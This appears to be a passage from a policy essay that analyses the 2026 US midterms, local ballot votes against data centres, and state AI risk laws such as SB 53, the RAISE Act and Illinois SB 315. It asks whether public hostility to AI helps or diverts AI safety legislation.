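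Headlines about a $250 million defeat for "crypto and AI" are even less useful here, because most of that money was not about AI. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of it to the cryptocurrency industry, including $64 million spent on a single Senate race in Ohio. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

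AI groups mostly avoided close general elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises a late-October analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of the groups' direct spending had gone to these races. Leading the Future then spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Spending on safe seats inflates a group's win rate, since candidates who would have won anyway count as successes.

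### Did the populists' targets lose because of AI?

Gage reports that the two populist groups went "11 for 11", with all six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of the Guardrails Alliance's losing. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so ten different people lost. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) independently lists three of them, including Husted, among the losers.

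Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from them. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that swing. The streak is also less impressive than it looks, because the swing moved many of these races in the same direction. It doesn't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, but one race isn't enough to show that AI does.

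Party also explains the results for the candidates the two largest networks supported. The table covers the general-election candidates Gage names, except those Leading the Future supported in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, for stronger AI rules | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future, for lighter AI rules | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |

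All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever side of the AI debate paid for their advertisements. In Florida's 25th district the networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat the safety network's Republican. Gage's guide says that Leading the Future lost every competitive general election it entered, but the guide lists Moskowitz's win separately from the safe seats, so the claim is true only if his race doesn't count as competitive.

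The biggest contest over AI came earlier, in June's Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, an AI risk law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Industry spending may have contributed to Bores's defeat, but voters did not choose an opponent of AI risk laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat in San Francisco in November with Public First's support.

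The advertisements these groups paid for often contained little about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement said a Democrat in Utah had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins with such advertisements has no mandate on AI, but may still feel grateful to the donors.

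Newsweek tried to test the effect of AI policy more directly by rating members of Congress from sceptic to booster. Thirteen of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost were boosters. Newsweek doesn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who won, so this count doesn't show whether boosters were more likely to lose. It also gives two of five defeated Republican senators as 60 per cent instead of 40.

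Newsweek's ratings are better evidence of how politicians combine these issues. On a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages on AI safety and on regulation were close. Among politicians, a party's position on data centres is therefore a poor guide to its position on safety.

### What the ballot measures decided

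The figure of 40 defeats for data centres in 41 local measures is well supported. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's report that there were 41 measures in ten states and Bloomberg's report that only one town voted in favour. Gage identifies that town as Harwood, North Dakota. But Reason reported the day after the election that opponents of data centres had won all but two.

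The count covers only places that had a measure on the ballot, and almost 20 of them were in Ohio. Towns that welcome a data centre have less reason to hold such a vote. But the polls also found wide opposition, so the location of the votes doesn't fully explain the result.

Most of the measures proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. Candidates for higher office made related demands. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the new senator from Texas, James Talarico, wants to end a data centre sales tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. The state's new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia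 with hard-line positions on data centres.

Campaigners can point to cancelled data centre projects. Heatmap, which covers energy and climate, counted more than 25 projects, together worth over $50 billion, that were cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, according to Understanding AI. Of the projects that faced opposition, 40 per cent were cancelled. But a cancelled project can move elsewhere, and a company can train whatever it likes in the remaining data centres.

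Data centres were of limited use even as an election issue. By Newsweek's count, Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against them, almost twice as much as all the AI super PACs spent. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests this was because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in harder races were more willing to campaign on it. CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

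### How three states passed risk laws

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 partly on the group's report. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Unlike SB 1047, it does not impose a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

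The official sponsors of California's SB 53 were Encode and the Secure AI Project, which work on AI policy, and Economic Security California, which is concerned with economic power. Economic Security California's involvement made the alliance wider than the safety movement, but it was still a small group of policy organisations, and Anthropic also endorsed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

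In New York, Bores wrote the RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after securing changes that brought it closer to California's law. Encode campaigned for this law too. Both laws came before the rise in Annenberg's polls and more than ten months before the November ballot measures.

Illinois passed the third law, SB 315, in the middle of that rise. The law firm Morrison Foerster says that the state enacted it in July 2026 and that it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. SB 1047, which failed in California two years earlier, would also have required a yearly audit. The timing is consistent with public anger having helped SB 315 pass, but doesn't establish that it did. Evidence that legislators were responding to the anger, or that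 groups from the backlash pressed for the audits, would be much stronger.

The best example of another grievance leading to support for a risk law is the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. It went on strike in 2023, partly over digital replicas of its members, and endorsed SB 1047 in 2024, as Understanding AI reports. The bill would have done nothing about replicas. An organisation that gets involved in AI politics because of its members' jobs can therefore go on to support rules against catastrophe.

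Even so, unions in general have not necessarily made risk law a priority. Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that if you asked the head of the AFL-CIO what should happen with AI policy, "I don't think there would be a clear answer." Bargaining over the use of AI at work is more familiar to unions.

Hostility to AI helped protect the state laws more than it helped create them. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a federal ban on state AI laws that could have blocked much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Leicht credits that vote to public anger. The ban's opponents had many different concerns, including child safety, artists' rights and the powers of the states.

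### The federal ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence is the most direct attempt to turn the backlash into federal risk law. Its sponsors are populists, and one had been warning about jobs for years. Casar promoted the proposal at the Pro-Human Assembly. It is much stricter than any of the state laws, which let companies build more capable models as long as they publish plans, report incidents or accept audits.

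It is separate from the moratorium on new data centres that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026, which would last "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation". *Understanding AI* explains that this design appeals to people who live near a planned data centre because they would get an immediate delay, and to advocates of safety, child welfare and workers' rights because they would gain leverage over the later law. But the delay would come first, and residents who had got what they wanted might lose interest before Congress wrote the rest.

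One forecaster joked that the moratorium had a "less than zero" chance of passing while Republicans held Congress and the White House. The Democratic gains in the House should make hearings on both proposals more likely. According to Stanciuc, Senator Ed Markey has predicted that technology executives will receive a large number of subpoenas. But a bill needs much more than a hearing to become law, and Trump, who opposes strict regulation, can veto bills until January 2029.

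### A European case

The EU's AI Act shows how a risk law can include rules that serve other interests. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no specific duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in 2023, after ChatGPT made such models famous. Organisations of authors and artists wanted one of these duties, which was to summarise the copyrighted material used in training.

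In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Creators' organisations and people worried about severe risks both had reason to oppose this, since it threatened the binding duties that each wanted. The final agreement that December kept the copyright rules and added stricter duties for models with systemic risk.

This is the best case for a broad alliance, because neither side had to give up its demand for the other's. But it depended on an unusual opportunity, since the EU was already writing one large law on nearly every use of AI and negotiators could add both sets of duties to it. An American state that passes a separate bill on each subject offers fewer such chances. The creators' groups also helped defend binding rules, which is different from asking for rules on catastrophe.

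### What developers have done politically

Much of the political action by people who build software has come from frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable models. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of these companies signed a letter urging Newsom to approve SB 1047, against the public position of some of their employers. Anthropic researchers gave money to Public First's PACs. Gage also lists Dream NYC, a group whose donors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, as an ally of the network.

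Activists try to win these employees' support. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for two and a half weeks. They wanted Google to promise to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to do the same. They ended the strike for health reasons without an agreement, but Trazzi told Understanding AI that support from Google employees had been crucial. He then organised the March 2026 protest in San Francisco around a conditional pause, a demand he thought Anthropic's employees could support.

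Like Coxon, lab employees who want a risk law usually believe that AI is extremely powerful, and many earn a living by improving it. Their letters and donations are therefore poor evidence that developers who are hostile to AI support risk law.

An open letter at Amazon is closer to what ordinary developers might do. In November 2025 more than 1,000 employees, including software engineers, signed a letter organised by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice that criticised the company's rush into AI. They asked Amazon to power its data centres with clean energy, give workers a say in how it used AI, and not use AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. These demands match several of the reasons developers give for refusing AI. The letter was addressed to the company, and its main requests did not include a law on testing frontier models.

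Developers may have joined some other protests that were not about their work. A photograph in *Meet the Rich and Powerful Entities* (Seidman, 2026) shows a congressional candidate speaking against data centres outside the Public Utilities Commission in Denver during the "Nationwide Walkouts To Freeze AI" on 20 October 2026. Programmers could have walked out that day, but the speech was aimed at energy regulators.

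Ordinary developers have so far had no visible role as a group in the campaigns for these risk laws. Some may have taken part individually, since a programmer can write to a legislator or join a general campaign without anyone noting that they are a developer. Federal filings could identify some of the software engineers who gave to the Guardrails Alliance and separate lab employees from the rest, because campaigns must report the occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200. The filings would not show what those donors thought of coding agents.

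The new laws reflect the same division. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger, but not a programmer at a bank who warns that managers are releasing AI-written code nobody has checked.

### Three readings of the record

Some people expect hostility to AI to help safety, some expect it to get in the way, and others see two separate movements. All three groups can cite the events of 2025 and 2026, but they make different predictions.

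| Reading | What it predicts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility makes room for risk law | Risk laws become stronger or more common as anger grows, with support from groups that have other grievances | A broad alliance saved state laws in 2025. Illinois added audits in 2026, but the role of public anger there is unproven |
| Hostility diverts effort to other laws | Risk bills stall or lose support as campaigns turn to data centres and jobs | Data centres got most of the attention, but three risk laws passed |
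| The two proceed independently | Specialists pass risk laws whether or not the public is angry, and local campaigns ignore them | This fits the drafting of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the local ballot measures |

Independence fits the writing of the laws best. Wiener and Bores were working on risk bills before data centres became a national issue, and the experts and policy groups who helped them did not need mass public support. The ballot measures had their own local organisers. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects them to Black environmental organisers' years-long fight over pollution and utility costs.

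It fits less well with what happened in Congress. The 2025 Senate vote affected every state AI law at once, and the specialists could hardly have won 99 votes alone. Hostility to AI can therefore help protect risk laws from being overridden, even if it doesn't lead to new ones. That help may become more important, because the industry still wants a single federal rulebook and Leading the Future says it will keep spending through 2028.

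The evidence for diversion is weaker than the scale of the data centre campaign suggests. Democrats and their allies spent the $140 million to win seats, and nothing suggests they would otherwise have spent it on safety tests. Diversion would be clear if a legislature dropped a risk bill to make room for a data centre bill, or if a safety group traded one for the other. Leicht's example of safety groups rejecting a federal draft comes closest, but those groups were also defending state risk laws.

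Risk could still become a larger part of the populist campaign. Tomorrow Together is spending an initial $1.1 million on research into how to talk to voters about AI. Its chief programme officer, Maddie Kriger, told the Associated Press that there could be "more and worse AI incidents in the next year" and that the group wants to be ready to act. Unlike a dispute over electricity prices, an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would give such a group a reason to demand safety tests.

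The next state legislative sessions will be a better test than the election was. Texas, Ohio and Georgia will have governors who campaigned against data centres. If those states end tax breaks and restrict construction but pass nothing on dangerous models, the case for independence will be much stronger. If their governors also push for audits or safety plans, and the groups that fought data centres lobby for these measures, that would be the first good evidence that the anger can lead to risk law.
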